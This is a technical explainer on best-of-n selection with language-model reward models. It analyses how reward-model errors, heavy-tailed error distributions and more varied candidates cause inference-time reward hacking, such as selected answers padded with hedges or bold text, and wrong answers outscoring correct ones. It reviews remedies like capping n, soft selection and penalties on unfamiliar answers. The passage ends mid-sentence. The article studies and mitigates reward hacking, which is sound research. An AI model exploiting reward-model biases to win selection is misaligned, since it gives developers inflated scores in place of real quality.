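A developer could use ties in best-of-n by picking at random from the top group. If quality comes in distinct levels and the top group contains only answers from the highest level, a random choice doesn't lower quality, and it removes the reward model's influence within the group. But if quality varies continuously, even a small lead in score is weak evidence of higher quality, which a random choice discards.

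Suppose a developer picks at random from the four highest-scored of 16 candidates, with $e$ at 0.5 as before.

| Within-prompt spread | True gain, top answer | True gain, random from top four | Error, top answer | Error, random from top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.07 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Both the true gain and the error fall by 32%, so the real share does not change. With varied candidates, the developer gives up half a point of quality to avoid 0.13 points of error, while with similar candidates, the developer gives up only 0.04 points of quality to avoid 0.26 points of error. Random choice therefore makes sense mainly when the candidates are close in quality and the developer wants to keep the reward model's biases out of the training data.

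A second criterion can do better than chance if its errors differ from those of the first. Averaging two equally good reward models with independent errors would reduce $e$ from 0.5 to 0.35. At a spread of 0.2, this raises the real share from 14% to 24% and the true gain from 0.13 to 0.17. Averaging repeated scores from the same reward model helps less because its biases remain. When Viswanathan and colleagues averaged four scores from Skywork V1 with different units switched off, specificity stayed at 42%.

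Their evidence that clustering improves a trained model comes from reinforcement learning, not best-of-n. In one experiment they built a reward model with a known bias. Four fifths of its preference pairs ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. The rest had two equally correct answers and ranked the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly", higher. A language model trained on this reward model's scores got better at following instructions at first, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges. When trained on clustered scores, it hedged less and kept its performance on the main task. This is the result to expect from the real share, because hedging accounts for more of the difference in scores as the answers become closer to equally correct.

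The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the four open reward models at two KL penalty strengths, and tested each resulting model on three benchmarks. Clustering improved 10 of the 24 results by more than one standard deviation and made no significant difference to the other 14. Those 14 include a fall from 51.6% to 33.4% on a maths benchmark, where one of three runs failed and made the average very uncertain.

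These results also help explain why reward variance can be both useful and harmful. Razin and colleagues show that high variance speeds up reinforcement learning. What the model learns depends on how much of that variance comes from differences in quality and how much from reward-model error.

### How bold text and lists become more common

A consistent bias affects selection more when the candidates are close in quality. Suppose a reward model adds half a point for bold text and makes no other errors. It compares two answers, one with bold text and one without, whose qualities come from the same normal distribution.

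| Within-prompt spread | Chance that the bold answer wins | Share of a perfect scorer's gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 21% |

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured biases of this kind with pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. For each feature, such as bold text, they collected 200 answers that contained it and made a version of each without it. ArmoRM scored the bold version higher in 98% of pairs, and FsfairX, another open reward model, did so in 95.5%. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the bold version won 80% of comparisons and tied in 19%.

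For lists, ArmoRM was oversensitive but had almost no average bias. It scored the version with a list higher in 50.5% of pairs and the version without it higher in 49.5%, so it never gave the two versions the same score. GPT-4 Turbo, which could declare a tie, did so in 53% of the pairs. Best-of-n with ArmoRM would therefore often choose between such versions for reasons that have little to do with quality. Over many prompts, those choices would not make lists much more common, but ArmoRM's bias towards bold text would make bold text more common.

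To see how a known bias affects selection, the researchers added biased pairs to a preference dataset. Pairs favouring bold text made up 0.7% of the data and pairs favouring lists 1.4%. The resulting reward model scored the bold version higher in 83% of otherwise identical pairs and the version with a list higher in 80%.

The researchers then used this reward model to select answers from Llama-3-8B-it. As n increased, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are modest for such a strong bias, probably because ordinary candidates differ in many other ways that affect their scores.

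The shares also rose with a baseline reward model trained without the added pairs, so the deliberate bias does not explain the whole increase. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the quality of the selected answers or vary how similar the candidates were. Some prompts call for a list, and choosing one for those is not an error. Their result is good evidence that selection can amplify a formatting bias, but it does not establish that similar candidates strengthen the effect.

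### Evidence from paraphrases

If similar answers have separate errors, reward models should do worst on paraphrases, but Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) did not find this in *Beyond the Binary*. They took 150 pairs of answers from six datasets and had three annotators estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The annotators classed 26 pairs as paraphrases. The researchers compared the estimates with the predictions of a widely used reward model based on DeBERTa-V3.

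| Pairs | Number | Correlation with people's preferences | Average error in the predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 26 | 0.631 | 0.176 |
| Distinguishable answers | 124 | 0.640 | 0.244 |
| Prompts with several correct answers | 106 | 0.572 | 0.263 |
| Prompts with one correct answer | 44 | 0.802 | 0.163 |

The correlation for paraphrases was almost the same as for distinguishable answers, and the average error was smaller, even though the paper's abstract groups paraphrases with the cases where reward models do badly. The reward model did do worse on prompts with several correct answers, which fits the Wimbledon example.

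The result for paraphrases weakly supports the view that errors shrink as answers become more alike. With only 26 pairs, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. Average error is also a poor measure for best-of-n. If people are evenly split between two answers and the reward model predicts 52% to 48%, its error is only two percentage points, but best-of-n will still select the answer with 52% every time.

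### Removing near-duplicates before scoring

Exact duplicates normally get the same score, so removing them saves computing time without changing which answer wins. Removing near-duplicates can change the winner if small differences in wording give each one a separate scoring error, because an answer that appears in 15 phrasings then has 15 chances to be scored too high.

Suppose 15 of 16 candidates are paraphrases of one answer, and the remaining candidate is half a point better. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the better answer is selected 26% of the time. If the developer keeps only one of the paraphrases, chosen at random, this rises to 76%. If all the paraphrases had the same error, removing 14 of them would not change how often the better answer is selected.

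Removing near-duplicates can also hurt selection. If the 15 paraphrases express the better answer and the single candidate is half a point worse, removing the duplicates lowers the chance of selecting the better answer from 99% to 76%. Repetition can be evidence that an answer is right, which is why majority voting often works. Removing near-duplicates is therefore safer when the developer has reason to think the model's most common answer is a habit or a common mistake. The software must also identify near-duplicates correctly, and a general-purpose embedding model might merge the right and wrong answers in set B.

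### Testing the effect of similarity

The method used to generate candidates can change their quality as well as their similarity, so comparing methods does not isolate the effect of similarity. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025) compared two ways of producing eight answers to questions about images. One sampled answers at a raised temperature. The other made small changes to the image and the wording of the question, then took the most probable answer to each version. The model, SmolVLM2-2.2B, chose among its own answers.

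A single ordinary answer scored an average of 43.8 across nine benchmarks. Selecting from temperature samples lowered the average to 42.8, while selecting from answers to altered inputs raised it to 44.6. Kaya and colleagues credit altered inputs with "superior diversity", but they also argue that this method keeps a higher correlation and stays closer to what the model learned in training. The advantage could come from more varied candidates, better ones, or both. Compared with temperature sampling, altered inputs raised scores from 0 to 4.5 and from 0 to 3.7 on two benchmarks, but lowered them by more than two points on two others.

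A more direct test would start with a large pool of one model's answers to each prompt, each with a proxy reward and a separate gold score. Researchers could then build candidate sets with the same size and average quality but different variety, and run best-of-n on each set with the same reward model. If the reward model's errors stay the same size as the candidates become more alike, the share of the proxy gain that also appears in the gold score should fall steeply, as it does from 80% to 14% in the first table. If the errors shrink along with the differences in quality, that share should hardly change.

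## How varied candidates can make reward hacking worse

More varied candidates give best-of-n a wider range of quality to choose from, but they also include more answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. The reward model can make large errors on such answers, and best-of-n will select an answer that is overrated by enough.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K in which a reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The question asks for the difference between Raymond's laundry and David's, which is 100 pounds. The top-ranked answer went through the problem in long numbered steps, but it halved David's 100 pounds instead of Sarah's 400 and got 50. It also ignored the required format for the final result. On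 another problem, the same reward model ranked a short, correct and properly formatted answer 976th.

### When errors grow faster than quality

Suppose the within-prompt spread $a$ and the standard deviation of the errors $e$ are both 0.5. Best-of-16 then gains 0.62 in true quality. Suppose a new sampling method raises $a$ to 0.6, but produces so many unfamiliar answers that $e$ rises to 1.2. The proxy gain almost doubles, from 1.25 to 2.37, while the true gain falls to 0.47. The true gain drops from 50% of the proxy gain to 20%.

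With independent normal errors like these, extra variety can shrink the gain, but the gain still grows with n. Results can be worse with real reward models.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. Each small model then selected answers by best-of-n, and the gold model scored the selected answers.

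As n increased, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. The gain in gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the usual KL formula for best-of-n, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ is the rate at which errors reduce it. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.3, the gain peaks at about 43 candidates and falls back to zero at about 180,000. Halving $\beta$ moves the peak to about 180,000 candidates, so a modest improvement in the reward model can make a harmful n safe.

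Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it still fitted results for up to 60,000. This is much stronger evidence for the formula than if they had chosen it after seeing all the results.

Larger reward models and more preference data improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. When a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the answers instead of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, the gain from selection was smaller because the answers were better to begin with. The peak still came at almost the same $d$.

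Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors cannot explain the fall. Either the errors are not normally distributed, or they depend on the kind of answer.

### How preference data affects the peak

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, their theory limits the gain to

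$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and $K$ is the most KL divergence that selection is allowed. The smaller of $K$ and the logarithm sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more candidates cannot raise the limit without more comparisons. The limit is also proportional to $\sigma$, so in this theory more variety in quality always raises the possible gain.

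To test the rule, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and found each trained reward model's peak gold score for values of n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve still explained 95% to 96%.

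Returns from data are therefore small. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

### Why very large errors matter

Best-of-n depends on the top of the score distribution. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the model's highest-scoring 1% of answers almost half the time. A reward model can therefore rank ordinary answers well and still fail in best-of-n because of errors in that 1%.

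Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme ones are much more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso argued in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that when errors are heavy-tailed, the highest scores are due mostly to error, and that a KL penalty does not prevent this.

Suppose good answers have a quality of 1 and ordinary answers 0, and the two are equally common. An answer that scores 10 is either a good one with an error of 9 or an ordinary one with an error of 10. The table shows how many times more likely it is to be good than ordinary, for three error distributions with a scale of 1.

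| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | over $10^{43}$ | 2.7 | 1.04 |

If the reward model's errors are normally distributed, evidence of quality keeps getting stronger as the score rises. With Laplace errors, whose probability falls by a constant factor for each extra point of error, the evidence stops getting stronger. With heavy-tailed errors, the evidence eventually weakens as the score rises, because an error of 100 is hardly rarer than an error of 99.

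Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that the result of best-of-n depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed, assuming true quality is bounded and the errors are independent of it. As n grows, the selected answer's true quality approaches the best possible level with normal errors, a lower plateau with Laplace errors, and the average quality of a random answer with heavy-tailed errors. In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, quality rose and then fell for every t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, where the tail is much closer to normal, quality was still rising at 512 candidates and would fall only at a larger n.

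Even when the reward model's errors are normally distributed, best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random if the errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones. In one simulation, quality fell as n grew even though the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

### Correct and incorrect answers as two distributions

When answers are either right or wrong, best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scored correct answer outscores every incorrect one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses this as a competition between the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers.

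Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and their scores are normal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of incorrect answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. An answer with a given score $s$ is equally likely to be correct or incorrect when the two densities are equal:

$$e^{-(s-1)^2/2} = \frac{1}{1.5}\, e^{-s^2/4.5}$$

The solutions are about 0.1 and 3.5. An answer that scores between them is more likely to be correct than incorrect. Above 3.5 it is more likely to be incorrect, and at a score of 5 it is about 8 times as likely to be incorrect as correct. The next table gives the share of selected answers that are correct, both in this case and when the scores of incorrect answers also have a standard deviation of 1.

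| Candidates | Incorrect scores with deviation 1.5 | Incorrect scores with deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 61% | 63% |
| 5 | 65% | 76% |
| 16 | 61% | 86% |
| 64 | 50% | 92% |
| 256 | 35% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 97% |

With the wider distribution, accuracy peaks at five candidates and is no better with 64 than with one. A set of 64 almost always contains a correct answer, but an incorrect one gets the highest score about half of the time.

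Yano and colleagues estimate where the incorrect answers catch up. With means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ for correct and incorrect answers,

$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

In the example, this gives $e^2$, or about 7. The formula indicates the scale of the turning point, not the exact best n.

### How well the theory fits real scores

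Yano and colleagues tested their account on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generating model, with 10,000 answers per pair and six open reward models. In their summary of three combinations of dataset and generator, each scored by all six reward models, correct answers had the higher average score in all 18 cases and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. Both conditions for an eventual decline held in 71% of individual problems.

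For the four reward models with full results, average accuracy over all problems kept rising as the number of candidates grew to 8,192. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork V2 model, for example, it rose from 33.5% at 32 candidates to 39.5% at 8,192. But with the same model, accuracy on the problems that the researchers classed as reward hacking fell from 15.7% to 4.9%.

The formula for $n^\star$ helps explain this, because the turning point comes at a very large $n$ when the variances are close. For one set of maths answers, the published averages give an $n^\star$ of about 40 with a reward model called RAMO. With the Skywork model, the variances are 20 and 19, and $n^\star$ is larger than anyone could sample. Averages over many problems are only a rough guide to each one, but the difference between the two reward models is very large.

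The shape of the score distributions matters too. On GSM8K, the scores of incorrect answers were skewed downward with all six reward models, so part of their extra variance came from very low scores, which best-of-n never selects. Normal distributions often fitted poorly. For the smallest Skywork model, they passed a test of fit in 45% of cases for correct answers and 23% for incorrect ones, while a skewed version of the normal distribution passed in 65% and 43%. The theory therefore identifies the right mechanism, but its formula assumes normal distributions and is not reliable for predicting a particular turning point.

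Gui, Shao and colleagues examined the top-scoring answers for 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt from each of four generating models. The highest-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, and all six involved MBPP+, a programming test. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 points lower at 32. With three other reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, any selection lowered accuracy by 8 to 17 points.

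The two studies are compatible because the 71% figure concerns what would eventually happen on individual problems as n grows without limit, while the 6 out of 65 figure concerns averages over whole tasks with at most 32 candidates.

### Whether quality can turn more than once

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. It may only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If the curve had a single peak, a developer could raise n until quality stopped improving and be sure of having found the best value.

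The theorem covers any bounded, non-negative measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose answers are correct if their proxy reward is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and wrong otherwise. Accuracy then rises to 61% with three candidates, falls to 5% with about 45, and rises again to 63% with 1,000.

Gui, Shao and colleagues prove a more careful version of this claim. They plot average true quality against score percentile and show that, as n grows, the average quality of the selected answer cannot switch between rising and falling more often than this curve does. If the curve has a single peak, quality therefore has at most one peak as n grows. The example with normal distributions meets this condition, since the chance that an answer is correct rises until the score reaches 1.8 and then falls.

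### More candidates or more varied candidates

All of these experiments with real models increased n without changing how the candidates were sampled. Aouad and colleagues, for instance, drew every answer at a temperature of 1. Drawing more answers from the same distribution makes an extreme score more likely to appear in the set, but it does not make any single answer more unusual.

A higher temperature or a more varied prompt changes the distribution that candidates are drawn from, which can alter the average quality, the spread of quality and the size of the errors all at once. In the table of accuracies, increasing n corresponds to moving down a column, while making the incorrect answers' scores more varied corresponds to moving from the right column to the left. At 16 candidates, moving left lowers accuracy from 86% to 61%. But if the new temperature or prompt widened the spread of correct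 answers' scores to the same extent, correct answers would again get most of the top scores, and accuracy would rise with n.

There is therefore good evidence that too many candidates can do harm, but the claim that more varied candidates do harm at the same n rests mainly on theory. Kaya and colleagues got poor results at a raised temperature, which doesn't settle the matter because the quality of the candidates may have changed too.

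### Limiting the number of candidates

The simplest remedy is a smaller n. Gui, Shao and colleagues split the prompts for each task in two. On one half, they used labelled answers to check whether the highest-scoring answers were worse than average, and lowered n if they were. They tested this limit on the other half. On the six bad combinations of task, generator and reward model, it raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with always using 32 candidates. Where the top scores looked sound, n stayed at 32, so accuracy didn't fall with a good reward model. Each combination needs its own set of labelled answers. Ordinary ranking accuracy identified the cases that needed a limit about as well as the check on top scores did.

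Yano and colleagues set the limit without labels. Their software fits two normal distributions to the scores seen so far and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. It stops sampling if the other distribution is wider and the number of candidates has passed the estimated $n^\star$, but it always draws at least 32. The table shows accuracy with a planned n of 8,192.

| Reward model | All problems, no early stop | All problems, early stop | Hacked problems, no early stop | Hacked problems, early stop | Sampling saved |
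|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RewardBench 2 model | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

Early stopping recovered only part of the lost accuracy. With 32 candidates, accuracy on the hacked problems had been 15.7% and 19.0%. With the Skywork model, a good reward model, early stopping lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points at any planned n.

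A fixed limit on the number of candidates sacrifices more quality. If quality is normally distributed and the scorer is perfect, stopping at 16 candidates loses a quarter of the gain from 64.

### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-n picks at random from the candidates, with higher-scored ones more likely to win. Candidate $i$ wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

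A very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a $\lambda$ of zero gives a random choice. If three candidates score 3, 2 and 0 and $\lambda$ is 1, their chances of being chosen are 71%, 26% and 4%. If those scores are exactly right, this softer selection lowers average quality from 3 to 2.6. Raising $\lambda$ to 3 brings the average up to 2.95, but also removes most of the protection against reward hacking.

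Gui, Shao and colleagues compared their limit on n with a soft version that uses ranks instead of scores. Both methods gained 9.2 points on the six bad combinations. Over all 65, the soft version gained 0.7 points and the limit gained 0.9, a difference too small to show that either method is better.

Khalaf and colleagues propose drawing the number of candidates at random, as one plus a Poisson variable. This method has only one setting to tune, and when scores are uniformly distributed, it closely matches the ideal balance between proxy reward and KL divergence. Their tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for the setting that gives the highest true quality, which requires examples whose true quality is known.

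Other methods keep the distribution of selected answers close to the model's own. Huang and colleagues introduced one such method in 2025. Yu and colleagues report that it stops quality from falling as n grows but seldom beats ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

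### Penalising unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* uses the reward model's own internal features to detect unusual answers. The researchers first had the generating model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answer training problems from GSM8K. They then trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's features for those typical answers. On an unfamiliar answer the small network makes larger mistakes, so its error serves as a penalty:

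$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\big\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\big\rVert^2$$

$T$ stands for the reward model's features and $P$ for the small network's prediction of them. Best-of-n then picks the answer with the highest cautious score.

The main experiments used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project and up to 512 candidates. The table shows accuracy at the best n and at n = 512. The small network was trained only on GSM8K, so the other two benchmarks test whether the penalty carries over to harder maths and to other kinds of reasoning.

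| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best n | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K with 512 candidates, the penalty added 9.6 points. The paper's figure of 15.5% appears to be the relative gain from the old method's result at 512 candidates to the new method's best result. The penalty also moved the wrong answer about laundry from 1st place to 996th and the short, correct answer from 976th to 1st.

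On the two harder tests, the penalty worked better without the reward model. Choosing the most typical answer was more accurate than choosing the highest-scored one, so the method succeeded partly because this reward model was poor. Much of the benefit may also come from formatting, since typical answers follow the instructions for presenting the result.

Computing the penalty takes about as much compute as scoring the answers once more. Its harm to answer quality is harder to judge, because every reward model that Yu and colleagues compared on GSM8K got worse at large n. If a reward model ranked answers perfectly, the penalty could only replace the best answer with an equal or worse one. Suppose a correct solution by an unusual method scores 2.0 with a prediction error of 1.5, and a weaker, familiar solution scores 1.5 with an error of 0.2. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, their cautious scores are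 1.25 and 1.4, so the familiar solution wins. A strong penalty can therefore discard the unusual correct answers that more varied sampling was meant to supply.

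## How to obtain more varied candidates

Developers can get more varied candidates by changing how they sample, which model they use or how they train it. Most of these methods slightly lower the average quality of answers, so they help best-of-n only if they improve the best candidates enough to make up for that loss.

### Why the best temperature rises with n

A higher temperature usually lowers the average quality of a model's answers and widens the within-prompt spread. With a perfect scorer and normally distributed quality, the selected answer has an expected quality of $\mu + \sigma k_n$, so a higher temperature pays off when

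$$k_n > \frac{\text{fall in } \mu}{\text{rise in } \sigma}$$

Suppose raising the temperature lowers the candidates' average quality from 60 to 57 and increases the standard deviation from 5 to 7. If quality is normally distributed, the best of n candidates has an expected quality equal to the average plus $k_n$ standard deviations, where $k_n$ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The higher temperature therefore gives a better best candidate when $2k_n$ is greater than 3, or $k_n$ is greater than 1.5, which first happens at ten candidates. Since $k_n$ keeps growing with n, larger candidate sets justify higher temperatures.

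The errors of a real reward model can change this result completely. If they have a standard deviation of 5 at both temperatures, the higher temperature is already better with eight candidates. But if the standard deviation doubles to 10 on the less familiar answers, the higher temperature would need billions of candidates to be better.

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and sampled 128 answers to each of 400 maths problems, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from MATH. A temperature of 1 worked best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest problems, as expected, runs at higher temperatures did worse on the first attempt but overtook the standard run as n grew.

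The useful range of temperatures is narrow, however. A temperature of 1.2 did badly in nearly all of their tests. In *Intent Factored Generation*'s programming experiments, the best temperature for ordinary sampling was only 0.52, even though the researchers tuned it for ten attempts per problem.

### Verbalized sampling

A developer can request five jokes with their probabilities, and repeat the request until there are enough, instead of requesting one joke many times. Zhang and colleagues call this verbalized sampling. They argue that the most typical response to a request for one joke is a well-known joke, but for a request for a distribution it is a range of jokes. The method therefore gets around typicality bias without retraining the model.

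The test used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers per prompt. The table gives the average embedding distance between answers, as a percentage.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Five with probabilities, after reasoning step by step | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

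Asking a model for a list of answers with their probabilities gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of asking for one answer. Asking for a list without probabilities achieved most of that gain, from 59% of it for stories to 89% for jokes. Human raters also found the jokes from plain lists almost as varied as those from lists with probabilities (2.93 against 3.01 on a four-point scale).

The basic version lowered quality, as scored by a judge model, by about 4 points out of 100 for smaller models such as GPT-4.1-mini and about 3 for larger ones such as GPT-4.1. Having the model reason first, or requesting further batches in the same conversation, removed most or all of the loss. Developers can also request only answers with a probability below some threshold, and lower thresholds gave more variety.

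Answers that a model generates in a single list are not independent draws, so the formulas for n independent candidates don't apply directly. The dependence may be an advantage, since the model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them.

Zhang and colleagues also used the method to generate training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition maths questions per method, and Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions. The researchers then fine-tuned three small Qwen models on each dataset and tested them on three maths benchmarks.

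| Source of the questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.8% |
| One question per request | 30.6% |
| A list of five | 34.3% |
| Five with probabilities | 36.1% |
| Five with probabilities, in several batches | 37.5% |

Models fine-tuned on questions requested one at a time did worse than models with no fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the way developers request synthetic data matters, but the experiment did not hold the difficulty or quality of the questions constant. It also varied the questions rather than the answers to one question, and did not use best-of-n selection.

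### Choosing the idea before the words

Intent-factored generation chooses an answer's content before its wording. The model first writes a short intent, such as a few keywords or a summary, at a high temperature. It then writes the full answer at a lower temperature, with the intent added to the prompt. Changing one token in the intent can lead to a different solution, while the lower temperature keeps the answer coherent. For longer tasks, the model writes an intent before each step of a maths solution or a comment before every few lines of code. A few examples in the prompt are enough to get an existing model to do this.

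*Intent Factored Generation* tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 182 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark. The model sampled comments at a temperature of 0.73 and code at 0.60.

| Attempts | Ordinary sampling | Intent first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 problems solved | 30 |
| 5 | 45 | 50 |
| 10 | 48 | 55 |

Individual programs were slightly less likely to work, but five attempts with intents solved more problems than ten ordinary attempts. The differences are only a few problems, so their exact size is uncertain.

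On MATH, coverage was higher for every number of attempts. With a small Qwen model, using the same temperature for both stages worked just as well on MATH, so the gain there came from making the model state each step before writing it. This also led the model to take smaller steps. On code, using two different temperatures worked better than using one.

The paper warns that the method is useful for reasoning only with a reliable verifier, and that a noisy one can lead to reward hacking. The researchers tried training a model on its own correct answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, but the model did not improve with either ordinary sampling or intents. Eight random guesses at such a question include the right option 90% of the time, so a correct choice is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound.

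### Drafting with a base model

Post-training removes much of the variety in a model's output, so a developer can use the base model for first drafts. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) had a base model write new training examples from three samples and an instruction-tuned model correct each one. In one draft, a school had to transport 45 pupils in buses that hold 23 each, and the base model answered that the school needed one bus and could put the other 22 pupils in its van. The instruction-tuned model changed the question to rule out a van and corrected the answer to two buses.

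On school maths problems, the average cosine similarity between examples was 0.31 for the Llama 3.1 70B base model and 0.42 for its instruction-tuned version. Correcting the base model's drafts barely changed their similarity and made them harder for GPT-4o to tell apart from real problems.

The researchers then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples from each source and tested it on 500 GSM8K problems. The model solved 21.8% of them before fine-tuning.

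| Drafts | Corrections | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Llama | none | 17.8% |
| Instruction-tuned Llama | instruction-tuned Llama | 25.4% |
| Base Llama | instruction-tuned Llama | 29.8% |
| Instruction-tuned Llama | GPT-4o | 30.8% |
| Base Llama | GPT-4o | 35.8% |

The paper's text gives 32.8% for the third row, but its chart and ablation both give 29.8%. Using a base model for the drafts added 4 to 5 points. The correction step added 7.6 points with Llama and 13 with GPT-4o, so it contributed more than the base model's variety to the headline improvement of 101% (from 17.8% to 35.8%).

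The advantage also disappeared once the researchers had about 100 sample problems to draw from, with three in each prompt, so the method is most useful when examples are scarce.

Similarity scores can mislead. When GPT-4o used persona prompts to write problems as different characters, the problems' average similarity was 0.31, as low as the base model's, but Zhu and colleagues found that they varied mostly in the incidental details of their stories. Fine-tuning on them gave an accuracy of only 24%, compared with 33% for fine-tuning on drafts from an 8-billion-parameter base model that GPT-4o had corrected.

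### Pooling several models

Another option is to draw candidates from several models. Suppose two models each have a within-prompt spread of 5 points. On every prompt, one model's answers average 60 in quality and the other's average 50, but which model is better varies unpredictably. With a perfect scorer, 16 answers from one model give an expected quality of 63.8, while eight from each give 67.1. If the same model is better on every prompt, pooling lowers the expected quality, because 16 answers from that model would give 68.8.

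Pooling therefore works best with models of similar ability and different strengths. There is little direct evidence for this. Wang and colleagues got their highest coverage when four models supplied the ideas, but a single model wrote all the answers. Pooling also adds a source of error, since the reward model may favour one model's style regardless of quality.

### Separating variety from closeness to the original model

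The KL penalty in preference training does two jobs, which become visible when it is written as

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta H(\pi)$$

The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is large when the model gives answers that the original model would rarely give. The entropy $H(\pi)$ is large when its answers are varied. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy its own weight, $\alpha$, in a method called Soft Preference Learning. Training then maximises

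$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

and the ideal result is

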